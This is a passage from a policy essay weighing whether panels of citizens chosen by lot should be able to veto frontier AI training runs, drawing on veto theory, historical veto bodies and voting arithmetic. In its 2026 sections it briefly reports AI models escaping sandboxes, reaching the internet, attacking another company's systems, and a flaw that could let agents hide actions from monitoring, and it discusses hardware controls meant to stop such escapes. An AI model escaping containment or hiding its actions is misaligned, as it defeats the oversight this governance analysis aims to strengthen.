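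|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 10 days | 0 to 40 | 0 to 40 |
| Auditor | 25 days | 10 to 40 | 10 to 40 |
| Citizens' panel | 35 days | 30 to 40 | 30 to 40 |

If the panel wanted fifty days instead, it would accept only forty to sixty. No change could pass, and the law would stay at forty days although nobody liked it.

A new veto player does not always matter. A panel whose ideal was twenty days would accept anything from zero to forty, so it would block nothing that the auditor didn't already block. Tsebelis calls this absorption. A sceptic can therefore argue that a panel either wastes money by agreeing with the other keyholders or makes every reform harder by disagreeing with them. But a panel that agrees with an honest regulator is not necessarily a waste of money, because it would start to matter if the regulator stopped being honest.

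Tsebelis does not claim that stability is bad. For somebody who fears the next training run, the whole purpose of the keys is to shrink the set of choices and make the run hard to start. The theory is a bigger problem for a veto over general rules. If the law required no testing, a panel with a veto over new rules could help keep it that way. This is a reason to give citizens a veto over runs but not over the rules for them, although Montesquieu and Fichte would presumably have preferred the reverse.

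### One deputy against the whole diet

The Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth took the veto further than Rome had. From the mid-seventeenth century, any member of its parliament, the Sejm, could end the session by shouting "I do not allow!" His objection also cancelled everything already passed in that session, because its laws were treated as a single whole. The rule, called the *liberum veto*, rested on the equality of all noblemen. Each deputy spoke for the local assembly that had sent him, and a majority had no right to override even one region.

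The practice grew by precedent. In 1652 a deputy, Władysław Siciński, refused to let a diet continue beyond its legal time limit. In 1669 another deputy broke up a diet in Kraków before it had finished deliberating, and the diet of 1688 collapsed before it had elected a marshal to preside.

Of about 150 diets between 1573 and 1763, 53 passed no laws, and the historian Jacek Jędruch blames the *liberum veto* for 32 of these failures, or roughly one diet in five. Failures became far more common towards the end of the period. Only 8 of the 18 diets under King Augustus II, who died in 1733, passed any legislation. In the thirty years or so around the reign of his son, Augustus III, only one did.

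Russia and Prussia wanted Poland weak, so they bribed deputies to veto reforms. To escape the veto, the Poles increasingly held "confederated" diets, which decided by majority. One of these abolished the *liberum veto* in the constitution of 3 May 1791. Another accepted a second partition of the country under Russian duress in 1793, and a third partition two years later took the rest.

The veto was not the only cause, since Poland also had weak kings and strong neighbours. It also had some merit. The political scientist Dalibor Roháč credits it with restraining the monarchy and helping to make religious tolerance normal in Poland while much of Europe was at war over religion. But protecting a country from its own king does not justify a rule that lets a foreign king close the parliament by bribing one deputy.

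### The Swiss voters' veto

Switzerland has let its citizens block federal laws since 1874, and its parliament still works. Under the optional referendum, opponents of a new law have 100 days to collect 50,000 signatures (originally 90 days and 30,000 signatures). If they succeed, the country votes on the law, and a simple majority of those voting decides. Otherwise the law takes effect, just as a measure in Rome went ahead unless a tribune vetoed it.

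Opponents have forced a vote on about two hundred laws, roughly 7 per cent of those open to challenge. Voters have rejected a little over 40 per cent of the laws put to a vote, or about 3 in every 100 that were open to challenge.

The early years were rougher. Catholic conservatives, a permanent minority in parliament, used the referendum to fight the governing Radicals. On one day in May 1884, voters rejected four measures, including 10,000 francs for the Swiss legation in Washington. The Radicals eventually decided to share power, and in 1891 they let a conservative join the federal government for the first time.

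The political scientist Leonhard Neidhart argued in 1970 that the threat of a referendum had turned Swiss politics into a system of negotiation. Before an important bill reaches parliament, the government sends a draft to the cantons, parties, employers and unions for comment. Any group that can collect 50,000 signatures has some leverage, so officials try to remove provisions it would oppose. After voters narrowly rejected a climate law in 2021, parliament wrote another that relied on subsidies instead of new taxes, and 59 per cent of voters accepted it in 2023.

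The 3 per cent therefore understates the veto's influence, because it leaves out every bill that lawmakers softened or dropped to avoid a vote. The veto can also harm people by delaying reform. The Swiss constitution had provided for maternity insurance since 1945, but voters rejected laws to introduce paid leave in 1987 and 1999, and did not accept one until 2004. Mothers who gave birth in the meantime could reasonably say that the delay harmed them.

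### Why Poland seized up and Switzerland did not

A Polish deputy could block a law alone, while a Swiss opponent of a law has to collect 50,000 signatures and then win a majority of the vote. A foreign power could bribe one deputy, but bribing a majority of Swiss voters would cost far more.

A deputy could also wait until the last day of a diet, when his threat was most powerful, whereas everyone in Switzerland knows when the 100 days end. A Swiss vote strikes down one law and leaves the rest of parliament's work in place. If parliament declares a law urgent, it can put the law into force immediately for a limited time and let voters judge it afterwards, as it did with its Covid-19 law.

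The comparison is imperfect because no neighbour was paying to paralyse Switzerland, as happened in Poland. Still, the faults of the Polish veto are specific enough to avoid. This implies that a compute panel should object by majority and within a fixed period, and that each objection should stop only one run. The signing scheme already works on one workload at a time, so an objection need not interrupt a data centre's other customers. If the panel could also stop a run halfway, the developer would not have to lose the work already done, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one.

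A panel of fifty-one would still be closer to Poland in how easily it could be bribed. A majority of twenty-six would be harder to bribe than one person, but much easier than several million.

### People who cannot wait

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has a personal reason to dislike delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

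Suppose a vetoed model would have led to a drug that saves a thousand lives a month. If the veto delays the drug by three months, three thousand more people die. Their families will never know that a panel was involved, whereas everybody will know if the panel allows a run that ends in disaster. Citizens who worry about blame would therefore tend to veto too often.

This objection is serious, but the loss from delay is usually smaller than it looks. A drug has to pass years of trials, and another developer's model may find it anyway, so delaying a run by three months need not delay the cure by as much. Delay also postpones any harm the model would have done. Amodei himself goes on to argue for slowing down, because he thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. In November he still called stopping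 or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that he thinks developers can build it safely. A panel would come close to stopping AI development if it blocked every run, but not if it blocked just one.

### Rivals who are not bound

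A citizens' panel could stop a training run in California but not one in Shanghai. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants any slowdown to come with limits on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy, and with better protection against model theft. He fears that authoritarian states could otherwise build the most powerful AI first.

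Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing called Amodei's proposal part of a "Cold War playbook". A veto that depended on China adopting one too would probably not take effect for a long time.

How much the objection matters depends on how far ahead the domestic developers are. Suppose they lead by eight months and each veto delays them by one month. A panel that objects once a year would barely reduce the lead, while one that objects to every run could erase it. Alberto thinks Chinese developers are too far behind for Amodei's plan to threaten the Western lead. Amodei also says a coordinated slowdown could preserve that lead. They may be wrong, but anyone who accepts their view cannot also claim that a veto lasting a few weeks would let China take the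 lead.

Competition between developers in the same country is easier to deal with, because one law can bind them all. The danger is that the panel treats them unequally. If it blocks one company in March and allows its rival a similar run in April, the rival gains customers for no good reason. Published grounds for objecting would help, and so would having the same panel judge runs that start close together.

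A developer could also move its training to a country without a panel. It would need chips and electricity there, which take time to arrange, so the threat of moving is weaker for the next training run than for later ones.

### What stopped in 2026

OpenAI has twice come close to testing what happens when training stops. In August, Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held back its largest planned run until August 28 and, for two weeks, paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for release.

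The second pause came after a research model used a configuration error in September to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on October 1, with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that time, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws nobody had known about, and some of the agents reached the live internet. OpenAI then patched the software and tightened its network.

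So a large developer can stop frontier training, fix something and start again within two weeks. If training compute doubles every six months, as Ansari estimates, a run that starts 11 days late is only about 4 per cent smaller, relative to the newest runs, than if it had started on time. The difference is about 11 per cent for a 30-day delay and about 29 per cent for a 90-day delay.

When OpenAI paused, it chose the timing, knew what it was looking for and could resume whenever it was satisfied. A developer facing an outside veto would have none of those advantages. Its engineers might not know what would satisfy the panel, and its investors would have to guess how long the stop would last. OpenAI's pauses show that short stops are possible, but they don't show how much money or scientific progress was lost, and they provide very little evidence about a six-month stop.

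Outsiders also can't be sure that the repairs were complete. In October, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research disclosed several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the groups it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

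The September pause also showed that stopping AI computation can stop safety work. OpenAI halted evaluation as well as training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, and evaluation is how researchers find out whether a model is dangerous. The agents that searched for security holes also needed chips, so a citizens' objection that switched off all the company's frontier computing would have ended that search along with the training.

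Some safety research requires training the new model. Amodei argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers now worry about. By that reasoning, a veto could keep researchers from studying a new danger. But he also calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, which weakens the point, because researchers presumably have enough to study for a few months without the next model.

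A law could exempt safety work from the veto. Developers would then have an incentive to describe ordinary training as safety research, so somebody with access to their companies would have to check their claims.

### Inspectors instead of citizens

The sceptic can propose outside evaluators for that job. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of them ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would check that the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess both finished models and how engineers train them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment.

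Inspectors of this kind have an advantage over a panel that meets before a run. In the Hugging Face incident in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning is sound. It also counts against a key at the start of a run, since citizens reading a plan in January cannot see what a model will do in its sixth week of training.

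In October, Anthropic began to keep its promise by giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its results, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture is an odd choice for a scheme that depends on independence. It already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

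OpenAI has moved more cautiously. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert OpenAI's controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

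Critics say the assessors get much less access than an employee does. According to Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem free to talk to staff (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI may also remove confidential information from the team's reports. The company replies that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits it worked under, which is a useful protection.

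In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes, rightly it seems, that the assessors are credible and the work is valuable, but that the arrangement does not meet Altman's pledge. He is harsher about Anthropic's plans. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he doubts that careful operation can make the risks of superintelligence acceptable, and calls the safety standard Anthropic wants others to match "woefully inadequate". If he is right, inspectors who confirm that a company follows its own rules are checking the wrong thing.

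The larger weakness is that inspectors can't stop the company. Amodei describes their job as verifying, reporting and assessing, and the company still decides whether to continue. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in decisions. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, along with speed limits on AI that improves itself, but in early December companies were still admitting evaluators voluntarily.

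In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public while it leads the race it wants to slow. Amodei may be sincere, but a company in that position still has a large financial incentive to read an ambiguous report generously.

So expert inspectors are well suited to looking for danger but poorly suited to deciding what to do about it. They could tell a citizens' panel that a developer had skipped a test, and the panel's objection would give the finding the weight that Apollo fears it will lack. Giving the inspectors the veto would be quicker, but many of them depend on the developers for access and some for money, so they have a reason not to stop a run.

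### A smaller veto

Defenders of a lay key can answer much of the sceptic's case by giving up some of its power. The most useful concession is to make the veto suspensive, as Machiavelli's was, and leave the final decision to a second body. The delay has to be short. France gave Louis XVI a suspensive veto in 1791, but the legislature could need four to six years to overcome it, which for most purposes amounted to a refusal. For a training run, thirty days might be enough for inspectors to investigate a specific complaint. If the second body had not acted by then, the run could start.

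The panel would also need a deadline. If developers had to submit plans two months before a run, and the panel had to object within the first month, a full thirty-day suspension would end by the planned start date. The developer would lose time only if it submitted late or if the second body upheld the objection. This relies on developers knowing their plans two months ahead, which is more plausible for a run that needs a new data centre than for a change to a run already under way.

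Requiring a supermajority for a veto, such as thirty-four of fifty-one members, would address the worry that a few stubborn or corrupt people could block everything. It would also let more bad runs through, and a developer would need to win over only eighteen members to prevent a veto.

Finally, the panel could be limited to reviewing training runs above a compute limit. The shrinking set of choices that Tsebelis describes would then apply to only a handful of frontier runs a year, and a hospital training a small model to read X-rays would not need to go through the panel. Most testing of existing models would also be exempt, since testing a model normally takes far less computation than training it.

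None of these concessions binds a developer in another country. A legislature could suspend the panel's power if a foreign rival started a comparable run without any outside check. But regulators cannot yet confirm that developers at home have disclosed all their runs, so they would have to rely on intelligence reports about data centres abroad. Domestic developers waiting to start their own runs would be the most eager to believe those reports.

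## Whether silence should stop a training run or let it go ahead

A veto with a deadline lets a training run start if the citizens don't respond in time, while an approval power makes the run wait until they approve it. The two powers differ almost only in what happens when citizens don't respond, because if every keyholder always voted, a lawmaker could write a veto and an approval power that always led to the same result.

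### One rule counted from either end

Suppose there are nine keyholders and a run needs five approvals. Any five who withhold consent can stop it, because only four others are left. A law that let five objections block the run would have the same effect. In general, if a run needs k approvals from n keyholders, the matching veto takes m = n − k + 1 objections. For example, three of the nine keyholders can block a run that needs seven approvals.

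Any one of Rome's ten tribunes could block an action, so m was 1 and k was 10. Formally, this required unanimous approval, but a tribune had to object in person, so one who stayed at home in effect agreed.

The names of the powers can therefore mislead. On a panel of fifty-one, a veto that takes ten objections is equivalent to an approval power that takes forty-two votes. Citizens with "only a veto" of that kind can stop far more training runs than citizens who approve runs by bare majority.

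### When some keyholders do not answer

Suppose that three of the nine key holders are absent, four object and two approve. If the training run needs five approvals, it cannot start. If it goes ahead unless five holders object, it starts.

How often this matters depends on how often people fail to answer. Suppose a panel has ten members, and each member who votes objects to 70 per cent of dangerous runs (those that ought not to start) and 20 per cent of safe ones, independently of the others. These figures are invented. The table compares a rule requiring five approvals with two vetoes, one that takes six objections and one that takes four.

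| Rule | Members who do not answer | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five approvals, or six objections | None | 85% | 0.6% |
| Five approvals | One in five | 93% | 11% |
| Six objections | One in five | 53% | 0.2% |
| Four objections | One in five | 91% | 6% |
| Five approvals | Half | 99% | 63% |
| Four objections | Half | 49% | 1% |

If a fifth of the members are silent, the six-objection veto fails to stop nearly half the dangerous runs. Lowering the threshold to four objections offsets most of the effect of their silence. Steady, predictable absence is a poor reason to prefer approval to a veto, because lawmakers can allow for it in advance.

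Sudden absence is harder to plan for. If half the panel stops responding, the approval rule blocks most safe runs, while the veto rule lets about half the dangerous ones go ahead. Which failure is worse depends on how much is lost when a safe run is blocked, how much harm a disaster would do, and whether somebody caused the silence.

### Who can cause silence

Suppose a dishonest developer wants to go ahead with a run that all nine keyholders would refuse. Under the five-vote rules, he has to overcome five of them either way, by getting them to sign if silence stops the run or by keeping them from objecting if silence lets it go ahead.

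If silence lets a training run go ahead, someone who wants the run could prevent objections by sending the papers late, setting the deadline in a holiday week or burying the worrying page in an appendix. Afterwards nobody could easily tell whether five silent members had been intimidated or were just busy. If silence stops the run, he would need five signatures, which would be harder to obtain by forgery or extortion, and each one leaves a record.

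A rival who wants the run stopped can cheat more easily under an approval rule, where he needs only to keep five people from signing, than under a veto, where he must get five signed objections. The developer, who wants the run to go ahead, can cheat more easily under a veto. But the developer has better opportunities to cheat, because it writes the plan and supplies most of the papers, and this is a reason to require approval.

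A veto could include some of this protection. The veto period could start only when members confirmed they had papers they could read, and it could pause if fewer than seven of the nine had answered. Requiring seven answers would let any three members stall a run by staying away, so the organisers would also need substitutes from the same lottery, as courts keep spare jurors.

Silence could also have a milder effect than starting or stopping the run. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can block it. A set number of authorised parties would sign updates to the rules this processor enforces, and a chip that missed its regular update, perhaps every three months, would stop working. To keep the signatories from forcing ever more intrusive rules on owners,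 the design could always let a chip return to a simple baseline, such as a limit on how many chips may work together.

Their keyholders sign general rules instead of single runs, but a citizens' panel could copy the baseline. If the panel said nothing, the developer could keep running small jobs, including most tests of existing models, but could not start the large run. This is much better than switching everything off, although the limit on job size would need regular review.

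### How many objections should block a run

Even with perfect attendance, somebody has to choose the number of objections. The chance that at least m of n independent members object is the sum, for every j from m to n, of

C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j),

where p is one member's chance of objecting and C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j people from n. For the panel of ten, with everyone voting, the formula gives the middle two columns below. The last column assumes that one proposed run in twenty is dangerous.

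| Objections that block | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs stopped | Odds that a run with exactly this many objections is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 89% | 37,000 to 1 |
| 2 | 99.99% | 62% | 4,000 to 1 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 32% | 425 to 1 |
| 4 | 98.9% | 12% | 46 to 1 |
| 5 | 95% | 3% | 5 to 1 |
| 6 | 85% | 0.6% | 1 to 2 |

The Roman rule, in the top row, stops practically every dangerous run, but also about nine in ten safe ones. Raising the threshold from one objection to four reduces safety by about one percentage point and lets most of the safe runs go ahead. Raising it from five to six is a much worse trade-off, at least for anyone seriously worried about dangerous runs.

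*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) models organisations that accept or reject projects when each member sometimes approves bad ones and sometimes refuses good ones. Requiring more approvals lets fewer bad projects through but also rejects more good ones. The best number of approvals depends on how common bad projects are, what they cost, what good projects earn and how often members make each mistake. A simple majority is best in one special case, when members make both mistakes equally often and unscreened projects would be worth nothing on average.

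The last column lets us apply their approach to the panel. If all ten members approve, the odds that the run is safe are about 345,000 to 1. Each member who switches from approving to objecting divides the odds by a little over nine. The panel should stop a run once the odds fall below the ratio of the harm a dangerous run would do to the benefit of a safe one. If that ratio is ten, the panel should allow a run with four objections, which has odds of 46 to 1, but stop a run with five.

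A single objection should stop a run only if the harm from a dangerous run would be more than 37,000 times the good from a safe one. Somebody who thinks AI could kill everyone may well accept that figure. But if the ratio is above 345,000, the panel should not allow a run even when all ten members approve. The one-objection rule therefore suits people who are extremely worried, but not so worried that they would rather ban frontier runs.

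These results depend on which runs the panel sees. Sah and Stiglitz show that a panel should require more approvals when projects are worse, and fewer when they are better. Suppose inspectors look first and refuse 80 per cent of the dangerous runs and 10 per cent of the safe ones. A larger share of the runs that reach the citizens is then safe, and at the ten-to-one ratio the best threshold for stopping a run rises from five objections to six. This assumes that inspectors and citizens make independent mistakes, which they would not if the citizens mostly read the inspectors' report.

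In the model, a larger panel should also require more approvals, but the increase should be smaller than the number of members added. Letting any one member block a run violates this, because it requires one more approval for each new member. With fifty-one members as fallible as the ten, only about one safe run in 88,000 would go ahead. McCormick's majority rule for his tribunate avoids this problem.

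A developer whose plan is blocked might also resubmit it. Sah and Stiglitz call an organisation a polyarchy if a project that one unit rejects can go on to the next, until some unit accepts it. Drawing a fresh panel for every application could accidentally create a polyarchy. If five objections are enough to block a run, a dangerous run gets past one panel about 5 per cent of the time, but it would get past at least one of five fresh panels about 22 per cent of the time. A resubmitted plan should therefore go back to the same panel, or at least arrive with the earlier objections attached.

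### The most worried member

Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859, Thomas Austin released a few, thinking they would do little harm, and they became the country's most reviled pest. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate what happens when any one of several people can act alone. Even if they all want what is best for everyone, the person who most overestimates the benefit will go ahead. The more people who can act, the more likely one of them is to make a large mistake.

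If five AI companies without keyholders can each train a risky model, the most optimistic company arguably decides for everyone. Keys are a remedy for this problem.

But a key that lets one person block a training run brings back the same problem in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues treat a lone spoiler as the same case "with merely the sign reversed", and give as an example the vetoes of the UN Security Council's five permanent members, although national interest explains many of those vetoes.

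In their model, each person's estimate of an action's value includes a random error. Suppose a run is worth one unit to the world, and the typical error is also one unit. Each keyholder then has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking the run harmful. Even if no keyholder is selfish, corrupt or unusually timid, a group of four in which any one member can stop the run will block it about half the time, and a group of ten will block it about 82 per cent of the time.

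One of their remedies is for the person to imagine that her vote is decisive. Under a one-objection rule, an objection makes a difference only if nobody else objects. A worried member of the panel of ten should therefore ask how likely the run is to be dangerous if the other nine found nothing wrong. By the figures in the table, the odds are then 37,000 to 1 that the run is safe, so she should keep quiet unless she fears an enormous disaster.

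This arithmetic is sound, but the advice could be terrible because it treats her worry as one of ten equally reliable hunches. If she has noticed that a safety test is missing, and the others did not read that page, she learns almost nothing from their approval. She should show them the page. Sharing information is the first remedy that Bostrom and colleagues suggest, and it is easy when the members are in one room. If they still disagree, a majority vote is safer than letting the most worried member decide, because it follows the middle opinion instead of an extreme one.

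Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own view. Much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them, and most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would presumably have voted against his leaking the Pentagon Papers. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, treats the objection as support for acting alone. Either way, the examples count against a lone veto, because they involve people who did something new, and a rule that let any one person block them would have stopped most of them.

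The objection to majority rule has some merit, since one citizen may be right about a danger that fifty others miss. A law could let her delay the run for a week and put her reasons in writing, while only a larger group could block it. If she were wrong, the developer would lose a week.

### Ten votes from one briefing

All these percentages assume that members make their mistakes independently, but ten citizens who read the same briefing, hear the same witnesses and talk over lunch will share some of their mistakes. In the extreme case, they all follow the briefing, and the panel decides as a single member would. It then stops 70 per cent of dangerous runs and 20 per cent of safe ones, however many objections the law requires.

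A milder case is more realistic. Suppose the briefing leaves out the danger for one dangerous run in five, and each member then objects only 20 per cent of the time, as they would to a safe run. For the other four, each member objects 82.5 per cent of the time. Averaged over all dangerous runs, a member still objects 70 per cent of the time, so testing members one by one would reveal no change.

The panel would do considerably worse with the shared briefing than if its members judged independently. Under the Roman rule, where one objection blocks a run, a panel of independent members misses about one dangerous run in 170,000, while a panel with the shared briefing misses one in 47. The rule seemed nearly certain to stop dangerous runs mostly because members were assumed to be independent. If six objections are needed to block a run, the shared briefing reduces the share of dangerous runs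 stopped from 85 per cent to 79 per cent.

Adding members does not help when they all rely on the same briefing. A majority vote among fifty-one independent members would stop 99.9 per cent of the dangerous runs and almost none of the safe ones. With the shared briefing, a majority vote would stop about 80 per cent of the dangerous runs, whether there were fifty-one members or five hundred. Stopping the remaining fifth depends on whoever wrote the briefing.

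A second briefing, written by different people, would help more than adding another forty members. The organisers could give each half of the panel a different version, then bring the two halves together before the vote. Members would lose some time correcting each other, but a danger described in only one version would at least come up.

### Licences that run out

The law could also let the panel make further decisions during a run, which raises the question of silence again. Under an expiring licence, the run stops on a set date unless the keyholders renew the licence, so they hold a repeated approval power. Under a revocable licence, the run continues until they withdraw permission, which gives them a repeated chance to veto it.

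The hardware proposals include both defaults. Sastry and colleagues describe a signed certificate on the chip that a regulator would renew periodically. If the regulator let it expire, the chip would stop or slow down. They also suggest that cloud companies could restrict a customer's access at any time if somebody detected a violation, in which case training would continue unless a company intervened.

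An important advantage of expiry is that it can stop a run without a message reaching the chip. Revocation needs such a message, and the developer may control the network. If the developer disconnects the data centre or blocks the message, the run continues. A revocation channel can also be attacked. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or even a misaligned AI system, could misuse a mechanism that disables chips remotely. An attacker who blocked licence renewals would also halt the run, but the developer would have every reason to report this quickly.

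The licence could expire after a set amount of computation instead of on a set date. Ansari describes a design by Petrie in which each chip carries a usage allowance that shrinks with every authorised computation. Under a thirty-day licence, a developer could connect twice as many chips and do sixty days' worth of training before the next review. With an allowance, the extra chips would only bring that review forward. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their operations, but Ansari thinks those counters would be weak against a determined cheat because they were built for debugging.

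More frequent renewals make a safe run more likely to be wrongly stopped. When a fifth of the panel of ten is silent and five approvals are needed, each vote has about an 11 per cent chance of wrongly stopping a safe run. Over a 120-day run, thirty-day licences require four votes, including the one at the start, and the chance of at least one wrongful stop is about 36 per cent. With weekly licences, it is about 85 per cent. These figures assume that the votes are independent. The same people would be voting each time, so the true figures would probably be lower, but attendance might also get worse as the months passed.

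Long licences, by contrast, let training continue for longer after a danger appears. If a danger appears on a random day and nobody notices it until the next renewal, a thirty-day licence allows another fifteen days of training on average, an eighth of the run. A revocable licence can stop the run sooner if inspectors inside the company raise the alarm, but it can take much longer if they don't, because nobody has to check by a set date.

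The two rules can be combined, so that silence stops a run at each renewal but lets it continue in between. The run could need renewal every thirty days, and the panel could suspend it between renewals if an inspector reported something specific. If too few members answered at a renewal, the developer could work under the small-job limit for a few days while substitutes read the papers. The run would pause, but testing could continue, and the developer would lose days instead of the whole project. This would be more complicated than a plain veto, and the citizens would need to stay available for four months.

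### What a pilot would have to measure

Nobody has the real figures for these tables. A pilot could collect some of them without new chips, using mock applications. Real frontier runs are too rare for this, since at ten a year it would take decades to learn how often a panel errs.

The organisers could use plans for finished runs, with the names removed, and plans in which experts had hidden a fault such as a missing test. They would tell a random selection of panels that silence lets the run start, and tell the rest that silence stops it. Random assignment matters because the rule may change how people behave as well as how their votes add up. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, make this point about organisations in general. A hesitant citizen might try harder if she knew that her silence would let a dangerous run begin, or she might be relieved that she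 didn't have to sign anything.

For each rule, the organisers would need to record:

- how often a member objects to a faulty plan and to a sound one;
- how many members do not answer, whether because they are absent or because they cannot decide;
- how long they take, and how attendance changes over several renewals;
- how much silence a hired team can cause by sending papers late, hiding pages or flooding members with messages.

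They would also need to know how much the number of objectors varies from vote to vote, to find out how far members share their mistakes. If ten independent members each object to a faulty plan 70 per cent of the time, the number of objectors has a standard deviation of about 1.4. With the misleading briefing described earlier, it is about 2.8. A pilot that reported only the average would not show this difference, because the average is seven objectors in both cases.

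Shared mistakes also mean the pilot must be larger. Estimating a member's objection rate to within five percentage points takes about 320 independent judgements. Ten people looking at thirty-two faulty plans would cast 320 votes, but with that briefing problem the votes would be only as informative as about 87 independent ones. The organisers would need well over a hundred plans, or many small panels with separately written briefings.

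Planted faults only test whether citizens notice dangers that an expert has already thought of. A pilot also can't measure how many real applications would be dangerous, or how much harm a bad run would do compared with the good of a safe one. Legislators would have to estimate both, and they should do so before seeing the results, so that nobody can choose estimates that justify the rule they already wanted.

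## What citizens chosen by lot have done with powers to block and to accuse

No panel of citizens has yet had the power to stop a training run, so nobody knows how well one would use it. But people chosen by lot have held binding powers elsewhere. In classical Athens they annulled decrees of the assembly, in the United States they can refuse criminal charges, and in Japan they can order a charge that prosecutors have declined to bring. Their records give some evidence of whether ordinary people can judge a hard question and whether they dare to refuse someone powerful.

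| Body | Who sits | Votes needed | If the votes are not there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athenian court | Usually 501 or more men, for a day | A majority, to annul a decree | The decree stands |
| US federal grand jury | 16 to 23 citizens, for months | 12, to approve a charge | No serious charge |
| Japanese Prosecution Review Commission | 11 citizens, for six months | 8, on two separate occasions, to force a charge | The prosecutors' refusal to charge stands |

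### Athenian jurors against the assembly

Any Athenian citizen could propose a decree in the assembly, where thousands of men voted on it. From about 415 BC, any citizen could also challenge a decree in court, with a suit called a *graphe paranomon*. Swearing an oath that he would bring the suit suspended the decree until the trial, and he could do this even before the assembly had voted. If most of the jurors sided with the challenger, they quashed the decree (Hansen 2010, *The Concepts of Demos, Ekklesia, and Dikasterion in Classical Athens*). They usually fined its proposer too, and a proposer convicted three times lost his political rights.

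Each year Athens drew 6,000 jurors by lot from male citizens aged thirty or over who had volunteered. By the later fourth century BC, officials drew the jury for each court on the morning of the trial, which left little time to bribe anyone. The jurors heard both sides, voted in secret without discussing the case, and went home the same day.

An accuser who won less than a fifth of the votes owed a thousand drachmas, when a day's work might earn one or two. *The Crown Trial and Athenian Legal Procedure in Public Cases* argues that he also lost the right to bring any public case in future, not only suits of the same kind. The trial in the title began with a proposal in 336 BC to award the statesman Demosthenes a gold crown. His enemy Aeschines challenged it, but the case did not reach court until 330. Aeschines won less than a fifth of the votes and left Athens. Still, he had held up the crown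 for six years, so a man with a weak case could get a long suspensive veto by making an accusation and being slow to bring it to court.

By inference, a compute law could copy the penalty and add a deadline. A developer that kept bringing baseless complaints about a rival's training runs could lose the right to bring more, and a panel would have to hear each complaint within weeks.

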